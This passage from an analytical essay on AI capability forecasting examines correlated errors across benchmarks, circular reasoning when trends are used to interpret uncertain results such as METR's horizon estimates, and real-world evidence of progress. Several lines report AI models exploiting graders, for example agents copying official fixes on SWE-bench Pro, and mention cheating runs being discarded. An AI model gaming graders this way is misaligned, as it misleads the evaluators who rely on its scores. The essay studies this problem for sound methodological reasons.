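Some errors clearly affect only one measure. METR's curve-fit penalty could not have affected AISI's cyber tasks, and FrontierMath's wrong answers could not have affected METR's software tasks. If one of these errors had caused the whole trend, the other measures would not show it.

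Other errors could affect many measures at once. Training on gradable tasks could raise scores on nearly every benchmark. Published solutions to several benchmarks can leak into training data. A model that tends to exploit graders may do so on any benchmark whose grader has a weakness. METR, AISI and Lyptus Research all measure difficulty by human working time, so they share the problems of choosing whom to time and how to treat missing times.

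A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n measures have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measures. With ρ = 0, the 59 benchmarks in the Epoch index count as 59. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 59 / 30, or about two, and adding more would hardly help. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a moderate value removes most of the benefit of a large number of benchmarks.

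Cheating on one benchmark is probably far from perfectly correlated with cheating on another. On SWE-bench Pro, agents could copy the official fix from a project's history. FrontierMath leaves fewer shortcuts because it keeps nearly all its problems private and has models submit a short program that returns the answer. Leaks are still possible. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but that could inflate only OpenAI's scores.

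Training on gradable tasks is a more plausible source of shared error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress accelerated on the first three, and reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as others. Progress on WeirdML was steady.

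WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, but have focused it on programming and mathematics, the main subjects of the three measures that show acceleration. Another possible explanation is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of speed would be hard to detect.

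If the training explanation is right, the higher scores reflect real improvement in programming and mathematics, but the acceleration would be a poor guide to progress on work that nobody can grade automatically. The explanation would cast much less doubt on growth itself, since WeirdML scores rose too.

A shared error also has to grow over time to produce a trend. For a true doubling time of 8 months to look like AISI's 4.7 months, inflation would have to double every year. Cheating alone is unlikely to have caused that increase on so many differently graded benchmarks. Agreement between several measures is therefore good evidence of rapid growth since 2023, but weaker evidence that growth has accelerated across all kinds of work. It barely helps distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of five.

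### Using the trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol

The trend can also affect how evaluators interpret new results. METR's three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it trusted none of them. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. To reach that conclusion, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

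A forecaster can reasonably use the trend to interpret one unclear result. Statisticians ordinarily combine a poor measurement with what earlier data suggest, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The reasoning becomes circular if the forecaster then cites that interpretation as evidence that the trend continues.

A worked example shows where this goes wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend predicts about 27 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July. Assume that this prediction has a standard error of one doubling. METR's estimate with cheating runs discarded was 71 hours, and its interval of 13 to 11,400 hours implies a standard error of about 2.5 doublings. The combined estimate weights each value, on a logarithmic scale, by 1 divided by its squared error:

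| Measured horizon | Standard error of the measurement | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 71 hours | 2.5 doublings | 31 hours |
| 270 hours | 2.5 doublings | 37 hours |
| 270 hours | 0.5 doublings | 170 hours |

When the measurement is this imprecise, the estimate depends almost entirely on the trend. A model ten times as capable as predicted would be estimated at 37 hours instead of 27, and nobody would notice the break from the trend. A precise measurement would put the same model at 170 hours.

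Relying on the trend is sound when the other evidence could have contradicted it, because the trend alone could never have revealed a break. The benchmark scores from OpenAI could have contradicted it, but METR doesn't name the benchmarks, and OpenAI chose which scores to share. The result must also stay out of later trend fits. If evaluators repeatedly use the trend to dismiss surprising results and then fit a new trend to the rest, the new trend will look smooth even if actual progress is not.

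Later evidence supports METR's conclusion. Epoch AI's index gives GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1 points, just below the 162.5 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier. A horizon of 270 hours would be 4.5 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6. At five points per doubling, GPT-5.6 Sol should have scored about 22 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored only six more. That difference would suggest a horizon of about 28 hours. Cheating on the benchmarks in the index would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so it can't explain why the increase was so small. The index could understate the improvement if scores on its benchmarks are already near the maximum, because a much better model would have little room to score higher.

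Evaluators and forecasters can also count the same data twice without noticing. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, used several kinds of evidence, including a benchmark trend. According to Globaia, that trend was based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes that version as combining hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public collection. The two indexes are not directly comparable, and because they share data, neither independently confirms the other.

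### Evidence from real work

Some evidence doesn't depend on an automated grader. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in software vulnerability disclosures after the arrival of Claude Mythos and treats the spike as a sign that AI is finding such flaws at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%, the acknowledgment credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

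A model can't produce these results by exploiting a benchmark's scoring, so they are evidence that recent gains aren't limited to tests. But they can't be used to estimate a doubling time. The odds that a mathematics preprint acknowledges AI rose eightfold in four months, much faster than any capability trend, so the increase must mostly reflect adoption and changing habits of disclosure. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities can also rise because more people are looking for them.

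Real output can also grow much more slowly than capability. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to deliver a piece of software, and the rest goes on planning, review and testing that AI doesn't speed up:

| Speed-up in writing code | Time per project | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | |
| 4 times | 70 hours | 43% |
| 8 times | 65 hours | 54% |
| Unlimited | 60 hours | 67% |

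Going from a fourfold to an eightfold speed-up in coding raises output by only 8%. Longer time horizons may not even double coding speed. METR explains in its January 2026 note that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Companies also need time to adopt new tools and reorganise their work around them.

Output can therefore grow slowly while capability grows rapidly, but a delay between the two can't explain every disappointing result. If delay is the cause, output should rise first where agents do most of the work and few other steps slow it down, as in the search for software vulnerabilities. If experienced teams used agents heavily for a year or two on tasks well within the agents' measured horizons and still finished no more work than before, the more likely explanation would be that the horizons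 overstate what agents can do.
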